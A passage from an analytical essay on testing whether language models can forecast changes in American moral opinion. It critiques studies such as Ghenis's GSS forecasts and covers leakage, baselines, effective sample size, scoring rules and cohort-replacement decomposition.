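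In some of the retrodiction tests, the hidden year came after every year for which the model had answers to the question being predicted. Kim and Lee call this forecasting. The average error was 4.9 points, compared with 3.4 when the hidden year fell between known ones. But the model had also been trained on the same people's answers to other questions from the hidden year. To predict support for same-sex marriage in 2018, for example, it could use the 2018 respondents' views on same-sex relations. Removing the 50 most closely correlated questions hardly lowered the AUC, so the model doesn't depend on a few near-duplicates, but the remaining answers still gave it a great deal of information about 2018 that a forecaster in 2010 could not have had.

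The most striking example has the same problem. The GSS stopped asking about busing Black and white children between school districts in 1996, and Gallup asked a similar question in 2019. The model's estimate for 2019 was very close to Gallup's result, even though the model had no answers to the busing question after 1996. However, its training data included answers from 2018 and 2021 to other GSS questions.

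On the same task, a simple logit curve fitted separately to each question's known years had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the model. The comparison somewhat favors the curves, because they need at least two known years and so leave out some of the hardest questions. On questions with exactly two known years, the model's error was 4.7 points and the best curve's was 5.5. The model is therefore most useful where a survey has little data. Moral backtests mostly use questions with long histories, for which a curve works about as well.

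### Partisan splits over COVID-19

Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (*In Silico Sociology*, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict how American liberals and conservatives would divide over the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic began.

Kozlowski and colleagues had a language model complete statements written in the voice of either a lifelong Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a lifelong Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton. Each statement mentioned the new virus and the controversy around a measure such as compulsory masks, then broke off at words like "I believe this is a". The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and collected 500 completions per wording for each side. A program measured whether each completion was closer in meaning to a phrase like "good idea" or to its opposite. In 84 percent of cases, the simulated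 Republicans and Democrats differed in the same direction as real Americans did in surveys.

GPT-3's training data could not have contained these answers, and they were less obvious in 2019 than they seem now. Psychologists had linked conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Some of the model's mistakes fit this earlier pattern. Its simulated conservatives were more likely than its simulated liberals to call the virus dangerous, often because they thought it was a foreign weapon. They were also more willing to require proof of vaccination on planes and in bars.

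The prompts still contained some later knowledge, because the researchers chose the issues after seeing which ones had become controversial and told the model that people were arguing about them. The model only had to guess which side would take which position. Assuming that liberals would favor precautions would have given most of the right answers, so the results on the 49 issues are far from independent. The test also concerned a gap between two groups at one time, not how far either group's opinion would move.

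Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction may be informative, because it may show where history departed from the course expected from earlier debate. That could be useful to historians, but someone running a backtest can't count correct predictions as evidence of skill while excusing wrong ones as discoveries about history.

### Forecasting 2024 from 2010

Ghenis's February 2026 preprint comes closer to a moral backtest. Ghenis gave a model the past percentages for a GSS question, told it to act as a social scientist at an earlier date, and asked for one number for a later year.

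The longer of the two tests used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to forecast 2024 from figures up to 2010. The model's average error over 16 items was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for a no-change forecast. For seven of the items, the table shows the share of respondents who gave the answer Ghenis classed as liberal.

| Answer | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Survey in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
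| Too little spending on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Premarital sex not wrong at all | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Against the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |

On 14 of the 16 items, the model forecast a change of only two or three points. Almost half of its gain over the no-change forecast came from the other two, marijuana and health spending. A much cruder rule would have done about as well. Adding five points to the liberal answer on every item gives an average error of 6.9 points, and adding eight gives 6.1, slightly better than the model. Nobody in 2010 could have known to add eight points, but the model's advantage over simply assuming a general liberal shift is small at best.

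Ghenis's methods include a linear trend and two other statistical forecasts, but the results table for the 16 items compares the model only with a forecast of no change. This is a serious omission because a trend forecast might have matched much of the model's gain. In the test by Strimling and colleagues, extending past trends clearly beat assuming no change over eight years.

The preprint is also inconsistent. The errors in the table imply that the model is 1.44 times as accurate as the no-change forecast, but elsewhere Ghenis gives the gain as 2.2-fold. Ghenis counts 15 of the 16 directions as correct, although the table marks two as wrong. Same-sex relations are listed as an item to be tested but are missing from the table. NORC's *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026) list March 2026 corrections to the 2024 answers for five of the 16 items, including marijuana and trust.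 Ghenis used an earlier release, so some results may change slightly.

The larger concern is leakage, because the model's training text ran to September 2021 and could have included published GSS results up to 2018, more than halfway through the period it was supposed to forecast. Ghenis acknowledges this risk. Yet the model doesn't seem to have used exact figures from its training text. The share wanting more spending on racial issues had already reached 56 percent in 2018, and the model forecast 37 percent for 2024. It may still have picked up the general direction of some changes. Marijuana was one of the two items on which it forecast a large change, and state legalization was in the news throughout the 2010s.

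### The fall that GPT-4o missed

The second test had much less room for leakage because GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023 and NORC first released the 2024 answers in May 2025. Ghenis gave the model six past figures for the share of respondents who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all", including 11 percent in 1973, 42 percent in 2010 and 62 percent in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 66 to 72, but the survey found 54.7 percent.

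We can compare this forecast with simple rules applied to the same six figures.

| Forecast for 2024 | Share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 |
| Pace of 2010 to 2021 | 67% | 13 |
| No change from 2021 | 62% | 7 |
| Straight line fitted to all six figures | 61% | 6 |

The fitted line did best partly by luck, because it lagged the recent rise. Still, GPT-4o's error was twice that of a forecast of no change. The model forecast a faster rise than in the previous decade, although Ghenis says it extrapolated the trend.

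Any leakage of later data should have improved GPT-4o's forecast. Its training text could have included the GSS figure for 2022, which was slightly down at 61 percent, and Gallup's poll of May 2023, in which acceptance fell by seven points. The prompt told the model to act as if it were 2021, so ignoring these results was correct, but it forecast a rise that even they did not support. Current models also missed most reversals in the recall test by Daryani and colleagues.

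In the test's only other forecast, GPT-4o predicted that 73 percent would support legalizing marijuana, with a 90 percent interval from 70 to 76. The result was 68.5 percent. Two questions can't establish how accurate a model is on average, but both results fell outside the model's 90 percent intervals. In a larger check on 17 items, GPT-4o's 80 percent intervals contained the 2024 result only 59 percent of the time.

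Ghenis also broke down the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations by party and age.

| Group | 2021 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 71% | −5 |
| Independents | 59% | 57% | −2 |
| Republicans | 43% | 36% | −7 |
| Aged 18–29 | 79% | 69% | −10 |
| Aged 30–44 | 68% | 61% | −7 |
| Aged 45–64 | 61% | 51% | −10 |
| Aged 65 and over | 53% | 45% | −8 |

Acceptance fell in every age group, so cohort replacement can't explain the decline. On its own, the arrival of younger and more accepting adults would have raised the total. The party figures are harder to interpret. Acceptance fell by clearly less in two of the three party groups than in the country as a whole, so part of the national drop must come from a change in the sample's mix of parties, either because people changed party or because different kinds of people answered.

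Ghenis interprets the larger fall among Republicans as a sign of political backlash. If so, the backlash was selective, since support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 56 to 60 percent over the same three years, while acceptance of premarital sex fell by one point and opposition to the death penalty fell by four. A model that treats liberalization as a single trend would miss these differences.

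### Whether the fall was noise

Ghenis argues that the fall is probably short-term noise around a robust long-term trend. Acceptance is still far higher than it was for most of the survey's history, a small dip around 1990 did not last, and 2024 was an election year when gay and transgender rights were in dispute. Ghenis also points to the survey's move online, although that probably explains only a point or two of the fall.

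The comparison with 1990 is weak, because acceptance fell by about one point then and seven this time. The 2024 figure is less than three points above the 52 percent in the General Social Survey counts for 2016, so the fall reversed most of the gain since then. Ghenis also overstates the gap by saying that the 2024 figure is well above any level before 2018.

A more basic objection is that a forecast cannot fail if a rise to 69 percent would count as a success but a fall is dismissed as noise. Noise also doesn't excuse GPT-4o's forecast, because Ghenis asked for the survey result, noise included, and the model gave an interval of only three points either way. If politics and survey methods can easily move the result by seven points, the interval should have been much wider.

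In Ghenis's defense, one cold winter doesn't refute a forecast of a warming climate. But climate scientists can say how much temperatures normally vary from year to year, and therefore how many cold winters would count against them. A forecaster of moral opinion needs to do the same before seeing the result. Ghenis partly does this with long-range forecasts from GPT-4o, which the preprint presents as registered predictions. They put acceptance at 66 percent in 2030, with an 80 percent interval from 57 to 75, and at 80 percent in 2100. The 2024 result is already below the 2030 interval. If acceptance is still below 57 percent in 2030, the forecast will have failed by its own standard. (The intervals need some work: the one for marijuana in 2050 extends to 103 percent.)

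Ghenis would rather have models forecast what people would value under conditions such as material abundance and time to deliberate, but nobody could prove such a forecast wrong with an ordinary survey. Ghenis deserves credit for calling the missed fall "a cautionary result, not a success story" in the preprint's conclusion, and for accepting that it disproves any claim that models can reliably predict long-term changes in values. Accepting this is hard to reconcile with dismissing the fall as noise.

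Later polls have not supported the idea of a brief dip. The table shows the yearly results published by Gallup (2026).

| Year | Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | Same-sex marriages should be legally valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69% | 70% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | 64% | 71% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 64% | 68% |
| 2026 | 62% | 65% |

Apart from the drop in acceptance in 2023, each year's change is within the margin of error. But four low readings in a row are hard to attribute to chance, and two of them came after the 2024 election. *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, the 2024 Gallup report that Ghenis cites, described a "halt" in the upward trend, and by 2026 Gallup was describing a modest slide. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 percent.

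The decline looks less dramatic in Gallup's longer record. Moral acceptance averaged about 64 percent from 2017 to 2019 and just under 64 percent from 2023 to 2026. Acceptance seems to have returned to roughly its late-2010s level after a peak in 2021 and 2022 that may have been partly chance. Even so, GPT-4o's forecast of a continuing rise was wrong by this measure too.

The latest published GSS results are from the 2024 survey. NORC is now running the next one (*Welcome to the 2026 General Social Survey!*, 2026), and its results will be the first direct check on whether the fall in the GSS continued.

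### Whether stronger models would do better

GPT-4o is far behind today's leading models, and a stronger model might have given a better forecast or at least a wider interval. Evidence on this is so far indirect. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) studied how predictions about people improve as developers use more computing power to train models. One of their tests used Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same adults since 1986. Models predicted each person's 2019 answers from their answers up to 2011.

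The best of 35 models predicted 65 percent of the answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent. Models improved faster at describing current opinion in the World Values Survey. For Myanmar, one of the countries the models described worst, about 83 times as much computing power might nearly eliminate the error. These numbers are rough because the two tests measure error differently and both estimates extend far beyond the models that Ziems and colleagues trained. Still, they suggest that a model can get much better at describing current opinion without getting much better at predicting later opinion.

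This result may not apply to the leading models. Ziems and colleagues tested only base models with up to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason through a problem or able to look things up. The models also predicted individuals' answers about many parts of life, including health and money. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a national average, so forecasting a country's opinion could be easier.

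Other recent work tests somewhat newer models on different tasks. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested how well four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, could estimate how much support for climate action people in different countries believe there is. Three of the four models had training text from after the survey's results came out, though the researchers checked for signs of memorization. The study compares countries at one time and doesn't test predictions of change. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' estimates of how favorably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. Such views can change within weeks.

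No published study seems to have repeated Ghenis's clean test with a leading model. The 2026 GSS would suit such a test because its answers can't yet be in any model's training text. A tester could collect forecasts now for every repeated moral question and publish them with intervals, alongside the no-change and trend forecasts. The tester should also say in advance how large a miss would count as a failure.

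## Scoring the results when few changes are independent

A forecaster who made a prediction for every repeated moral question in the General Social Survey would get dozens of scores from a single year. Many of those scores wouldn't be independent, because the questions measure parts of the same change. A single guess in 1990 that Americans would become more relaxed about sex would have been right about premarital sex, same-sex relations and same-sex marriage.

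### Why 16 questions can count as three

In *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, Inglehart (2018) traces much of this change to economic and physical security. He argues that security weakens norms that stigmatize any sex not linked to reproduction, and strengthens "individual-choice norms". An earlier article version groups acceptance of divorce, abortion, homosexuality and gender equality under these individual-choice norms. It estimates a lag of 40 to 50 years between the security that Western societies reached after the Second World War and changes such as the legalization of same-sex marriage. If Inglehart is right, the answers to questions on all these subjects depend partly on one cause. A decline in religious belief would also link them.

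Statisticians measure such links by the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that always move together. If n items have an average correlation of ρ, their average score is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of unrelated items, called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With an average correlation of 0.3, 16 items have an effective sample size of 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) = 16 / 5.5, or about 2.9. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from item to item, but not an error that all the items share.

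| Average correlation | 16 items count as | 60 items count as | 1,000 items count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many items the tester adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion about any set of related information sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

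Politics can also make opinions on different questions move together. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) combined 364 survey questions into 66 series, each tracking American opinion on one policy area. They tested 21 long series on subjects that regularly divide the parties, such as taxation and health. In 20 of them, opinion on average moved away from the position of the president's party, so people wanted less government under Democrats and more under Republicans.

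Coggins and colleagues call the probability of getting 20 out of 21 "trivially small", which would be true if the series were independent. But some of them overlap (abortion has its own series and is also part of the privacy series), and all of them respond to the same presidents. The White House changed parties only eight times between 1950 and 2010.

### Which correlation to measure

The 0.3 in the example is assumed, but a tester needs a measured value. Correlating the yearly percentages would give a figure that is far too high, because any two series that rise for 50 years will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated.

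If the score is the average error, the tester should correlate the forecast errors. If the score is the forecaster's lead over a simple rule, the tester should correlate the differences between their scores on each item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing language models by such differences and allowing for related questions when calculating the uncertainty. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops tests of this kind for economic forecasts covering many countries.

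Correlations between changes in opinion are a useful substitute for correlations between forecast errors when the forecast is no change, because each error then equals the change. For other forecasts, the two sets of correlations can differ a lot. If a forecaster correctly predicts a general liberal shift, the remaining errors may be nearly uncorrelated even though the changes were closely correlated.

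One cutoff date isn't enough to measure how strongly the errors on different items are correlated. If a forecaster is about five points too low on every item, the errors in that one test differ only by small random amounts, so they look unrelated even though they share a cause. The tester has to repeat the forecasts from several cutoff dates, correlate the errors for each pair of items across those dates, and average the correlations. These forecasts should cover as long a period as those in the real test, because sampling error hides much of the correlation between changes over only two years.

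The General Social Survey is too short to do this well, because it covers only three non-overlapping 14-year periods. The tester should therefore report the effective sample size for a range of plausible correlations, as in the table above. Leakage also affects modern models' forecasts from older cutoff dates, so for these models, correlations between the changes are probably the best available substitute.

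### Recounting the hits in Ghenis's test

Ghenis's forecasts from 2010 to 2024 predicted the direction of change correctly in 14 of 16 cases, not 15. The table below lists them, with changes in percentage points toward the answer Ghenis classed as liberal. The last column shows how a rule that always predicts a liberal shift would have done.

| Item | Actual change | Model's forecast | Model right | Liberal rule right |
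|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of ban on school prayer | +2 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Women suited to politics | +3 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| More spending on education | +4 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Favors gun permits | −4 | −2 | Yes | No |
| Calls self liberal | 0 | +2 | No | No |
| More spending on environment | +9 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| More spending on health | +14 | +20 | Yes | Yes |
| Most people can be trusted | −8 | −2 | Yes | No |
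| Most people try to be fair | +8 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Marijuana should be legal | +20 | +12 | Yes | Yes |
| Premarital sex not wrong | +12 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Government should reduce inequality | +12 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Government should help the poor | +11 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Against the death penalty | +8 | −2 | No | Yes |
| Abortion for any reason | +16 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| More spending on racial issues | +17 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
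| **Total right** | | | **14** | **13** |

The model and the rule gave different answers on only three items. The model was right about gun permits and trust, and the rule was right about the death penalty. Guessing by coin toss would get at least two of the three right half the time. Trusting other people also isn't an obviously liberal answer, and without that item the model and the rule tie at 13 out of 15.

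If the 16 items were independent, random guessing would get 14 or more right only about once in 480 tries. But six of the items are about whether government should spend or do more, and all six moved in the liberal direction. If the whole set is equivalent to about three independent items, the model's record is more like guessing three coin tosses correctly, which happens one time in eight.

### How many independent cases a test needs

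Before running a test, the tester can calculate how many cases it needs. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a standard formula for comparing a success rate with a fixed benchmark:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the benchmark's accuracy and p₁ is the forecaster's true accuracy. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, which is called its power.

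Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time from a coin toss requires about 29 cases, calculated as [(0.98 + 0.36) / 0.25]². Distinguishing 90 percent accuracy from an 80 percent benchmark requires about 107, calculated as [(0.784 + 0.252) / 0.1]². A correction for small samples raises these to about 33 and 117. The second comparison is the relevant one for moral change, because always betting on the liberal side got 13 out of 16 right in Ghenis's test.

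Testing the forecaster and the rule on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, but only if the two rarely disagree. Suppose only the forecaster is right on 15 percent of cases and only the rule is right on 5 percent. They then disagree about as often as Ghenis's model and the liberal rule did, and Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives about 149 cases. If the forecaster were right whenever the rule was, and on another 10 percent of cases, about 71 would be enough.

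### Counting moral episodes since 1800

History may not contain that many independent episodes. The table lists 20 well-known moral disputes since 1800, mostly in Europe and North America, and groups those that plausibly share causes. Its last column gives each group's effective sample size, assuming a correlation of 0.5 within groups and none between them.

| Group | Disputes | Number | Effective number |
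|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery and race | Slavery, colonial rule, segregation, interracial marriage | 4 | 1.6 |
| Political and religious equality | Votes for working men, votes for women, rights of religious minorities | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sex and family | Married women's work, contraception, divorce, premarital sex, abortion, same-sex relations | 6 | 1.7 |
| Cruelty | Flogging, child labor, cruelty to animals | 3 | 1.5 |
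| Drink and drugs | Alcohol prohibition, marijuana | 2 | 1.3 |
| Heredity | Compulsory sterilization | 1 | 1 |
| Honor | Dueling | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **9.6** |

The count could be much lower. Alexander, Welzel and Inglehart (2013) describe divorce, abortion and same-sex marriage as the newest frontline of a long struggle for emancipation. If the first four groups are all stages of that struggle, only four episodes remain. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues also treat the movements toward equality for Black, female and gay Americans as one type of change, a long cultural shift that continues whichever party is in power.

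But changes with a shared cause can still turn out differently. Inglehart puts abortion and homosexuality in the same set of norms, yet American opinion on the two has moved very differently, over the decades and since 2021. Treating them as one episode loses a test of whether a forecaster can tell them apart.

The count also depends on how the tester divides time and place. The rise and fall of Prohibition could be one episode or two. The list also relies on hindsight, so a proper sampling frame would add forgotten causes, some of them independent of everything in the table. About ten independent changes seems reasonable for the famous cases, but anything from four to 20 is defensible. The next table shows how much the count affects a test against coin tosses.

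| Independent episodes | Correct answers needed | Chance that a forecaster with 75% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
| 10 | 9 | 24% |
| 7 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 | No score is enough | 0% |

With ten episodes, a forecaster with real but moderate skill would usually fail the test. Even the most generous count is below the 29 cases needed for 80 percent power, and far below 107.

### Getting more out of each case

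Scoring the size of a change uses information that is lost when only its direction is scored. Ghenis's model gets full credit for direction on abortion, although it forecast a rise of two points and the actual rise was 16. If the forecaster's leads over the baseline follow a bell curve, scoring their size instead of only their sign is equivalent to having roughly 57 percent more cases, so ten episodes would give as much information as about 16 scored by sign alone.

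Testers can also score the size of each change, which can reveal how little a forecast explains. In the 2021 test of moral argument theory, Strimling and colleagues got 68 percent of directions right, but their forecasts accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in how much opinion changed, compared with 11 percent for the trend forecast. For periods before polling, testers can instead score the timing of events, such as a country's abolition of slavery. Neither measure makes related changes independent, since a common cause affects their size and timing as well as their direction.

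Testing the same change in many countries helps less than the number of countries suggests, because of Galton's problem. A mathematics test for language models offers a rough comparison. It contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, or 2,500 questions in total. Miller found that allowing for the repetition made the uncertainty 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to only about 700 independent ones. Ten countries debating divorce may be more or less alike than ten translations of a problem, so the tester would have to measure how alike they are.

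### Measuring the uncertainty honestly

A tester can avoid overstating the evidence by resampling whole episodes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-stage procedure that would work for a moral backtest. The tester first draws episodes at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original list, then draws questions within each episode in the same way. The tester then recalculates the forecaster's lead over the baseline. After 2,000 repetitions, the range covering the middle 95 percent of results shows how uncertain the lead is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to reworded versions of a question, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

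The choice of what to resample can change the conclusion. Strimling and colleagues reported a 95 percent interval that excluded zero for argument advantage's lead over the no-change forecast in 2021. But the interval covers only the survey's sampling error, not the possibility that a different set of issues would have given a different result. Their forecast errors for each of the 21 themes allow a cruder check. Argument advantage beat the no-change forecast on 15 themes, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. It beat the trend forecast on 11 themes and lost on 10.

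Resampling doesn't create new cases, as *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out about its own small set of models. When there are very few episodes, it can also be unreliable, and an exact calculation is safer. If a forecaster beats the baseline in all five episodes, there is still a one in 16 chance that luck alone would make all five favor the same side, whether the forecaster or the baseline.

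### Scoring probabilities

Asking for probabilities gets more information from each forecast, provided the scoring rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they actually believe. Counting correct directions doesn't reward honest probabilities, because it gives the same credit for being 51 percent sure as for being 99 percent sure.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that acceptance of divorce will rise. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 100 percent gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, penalizes false certainty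 even more.

The interval score does a similar job for forecasts given as a range. For a 90 percent interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times any distance by which the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. GPT-4o's interval for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024 was 66 to 72 percent, and the survey found 54.7 percent, which gives a score of 6 + 20 × 11.3 = 232. An interval from 50 to 74 percent, which is the no-change forecast with 12 points either way, would have scored 24. If the result had been 69 percent, GPT-4o's interval would have scored 6 and the no-change interval would still have scored 24.

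Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, together with the Brier and logarithmic scores. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In their example, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help predict who will win.

Even a proper scoring rule can rank the worse forecaster first when the questions depend on one another. Suppose a single cultural shift decides all 16 items and has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who gives it 100 percent on every item will then outscore one who gives the correct 70 percent in 70 percent of tests. The second forecaster scores better on average, but a single test won't show that. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate periods, each with its own cutoff date,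 so that no single event decides every score.

### Forecasts of surveys not yet taken

Preregistration, which means publishing the forecasts and the scoring method before the results exist, rules out leakage and prevents the tester from choosing favorable cases afterward. A forecaster can also cover many items with little extra work. Strimling and colleagues even included some that had been asked too few times to establish a trend. But the survey's change of method in 2021 affected every item at once.

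Surveys from new periods add more independent evidence than extra questions in the same survey. If items from the same period have an average correlation of 0.3, 48 items from one period count as about 3.2 independent ones, while 16 items from each of three unrelated periods count as about 8.7. But if each prediction covers eight years, three periods that don't overlap take 24 years.

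## Finding out why opinion changed

A forecaster can beat every baseline on independent cases and still know nothing about what people would conclude on reflection. In 1955 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer predicted that Americans would grow more willing to let communists and atheists speak in public. His survey had found that younger and better-educated people were more tolerant, and there would soon be more of both. In a 1988 report listed by NORC, James A. Davis checked the prediction against later surveys. The arrival of younger generations seemed to raise tolerance both from 1954 to 1972 and from 1972 to 1987, although people within each generation became slightly less tolerant in the second period.

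Stouffer could make this forecast without any view on whether communists should be free to speak. The same is true of forecasts based on rising wealth, better contraception, a court ruling or a change in party leaders' position. If one of these changed opinion, a correct forecast shows that the forecaster understood that cause. The forecast is evidence about idealized endorsement only if the cause was reflective, meaning that it gave people relevant information, arguments or experience, which they then weighed. A non-reflective cause would have led them to the same answer whether or not there were good reasons for it.

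### New people or changed minds

Public opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with other views take their place. The second process is called cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same period. In this invented example, approval of a practice rises from 38 to 57 percent.

| Born | Share of adults, 1990 | Share of adults, 2010 | Approve, 1990 | Approve, 2010 |
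|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1935 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1935–1959 | 50% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| 1960 or later | 20% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| **All adults** | **100%** | **100%** | **38%** | **57%** |

If nobody had changed their mind, each cohort would have had its 1990 approval rate in 2010, and total approval would have been 0.10 × 20 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.45 × 60 = 47 percent. Cohort replacement therefore accounts for 9 of the 19 points, and change within cohorts accounts for the other 10.

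The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh's method, published in 1989, does this with individual birth years. It fits a straight-line equation to everyone's answers:

opinion = a + b₁ × survey year + b₂ × birth year

change within cohorts = b₁ × years between the first and last survey

cohort replacement = b₂ × rise in the population's average birth year

In the example, b₁ is 10 points over 20 years, or 0.5 points a year. If the three groups' average birth years are 1920, 1945 and 1970, each later birth year adds 0.8 points, and the population's average birth year rises by 11.25 years. Multiplying 0.8 by 11.25 gives the same 9 points.

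*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to the share of Americans calling same-sex relations "not wrong at all". The table is in percentage points. The parts don't add up exactly because straight lines fit the data imperfectly.

| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
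|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

(Their text gives the total as 37 points, but their percentages imply 47.)

Opinion looked flat until 1991 because more accepting generations were arriving while people already in the population became less accepting. A 1991 forecast based only on cohort replacement, even with its future contribution known exactly, would have been a rise of 13 points by 2018. The actual rise was over 43 points.

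The sociologist Dawn Baunach told KCUR (2013) that 72 percent of Americans disapproved of same-sex marriage in 1988 and that disapproval had fallen by almost half by 2010. Her decomposition attributed only about a third of the change to cohort replacement.

Hout found that differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for most of the attitudes studied, 195 of 283 GSS variables. Hout compared how much of the variation in people's answers each explained, which isn't the same as how many points each added to the total change in opinion. Hout also warned against relying on Firebaugh's method, which assumes that opinion changes in a straight line.

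Neither method can isolate the effect of growing older, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. The cohort part also needs explaining. When Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in education, religious attendance, political views, family structure, region and ethnicity, the cohort part for the whole period shrank by 46 percent, while the part within cohorts hardly changed. Nearly half of the apparent effect of birth year may therefore come from such differences between generations.

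Decomposing opinion change into cohort replacement and individual change narrows the search for causes by showing whose views need explaining. It doesn't show whether people reflected on the question. Cohort replacement may still involve reflection, since some young people may have thought harder about the question than their grandparents did, and a 60-year-old who switches sides may only be following the neighbors.

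### How often adults change their minds

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can show whether a change of answer lasts. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used GSS panels that interviewed people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They fitted this equation to 183 items:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

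Suppose someone approves of a practice in the first interview and disapproves in the second. If they have really changed their mind, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves toward 1. If the second answer was a passing mood or a mistake, the first predicts the third just as well, and φ is 0.5. The number β measures how predictable the third answer is overall.

For 75 of the 183 items, Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change, and for most of the rest they found little. Between the first two interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again by chance. The actual number was 147, so perhaps 18 people, under 1 percent of the sample, had changed their minds for good.

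Gay rights were the exception, with all six items on the subject showing lasting change in individuals' views. Support for legalizing marijuana was also rising fast in those years, but there were only weak signs that individuals had lastingly changed their minds, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute that trend mainly to cohort replacement.

Vaisey and Kiley used a stricter method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) than they had the year before. They analyzed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. A model in which people keep returning to a settled view fitted better in 71 percent of them, and a model of lasting change fitted better in 16 percent. The model of lasting change fitted better in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. It did not do so for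 any moral opinion, including opinions on gay rights.

These results don't show that adults' views are fixed. The 2020 method can't detect a shift that moves everyone equally, and random errors in people's answers make lasting change harder to see. Four years is also a short time for opinion to change. If 1 percent of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move ten points in twenty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer panels that attitudes shift after major life transitions.

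Strong views may be less fixed than they look. In *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, Klein and Stavrova (2023) followed 16,238 Americans and Dutch people for up to 13 years. Those who started with extreme views changed more than moderates did, and tended to move toward the middle. Some of this shift comes from measurement error, since a person who ticks the end of a scale by accident can only move inward next time. Klein and Stavrova reduced this error by averaging related questions and, in the Dutch data, by using many rounds of the survey.

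### What moved people on same-sex marriage

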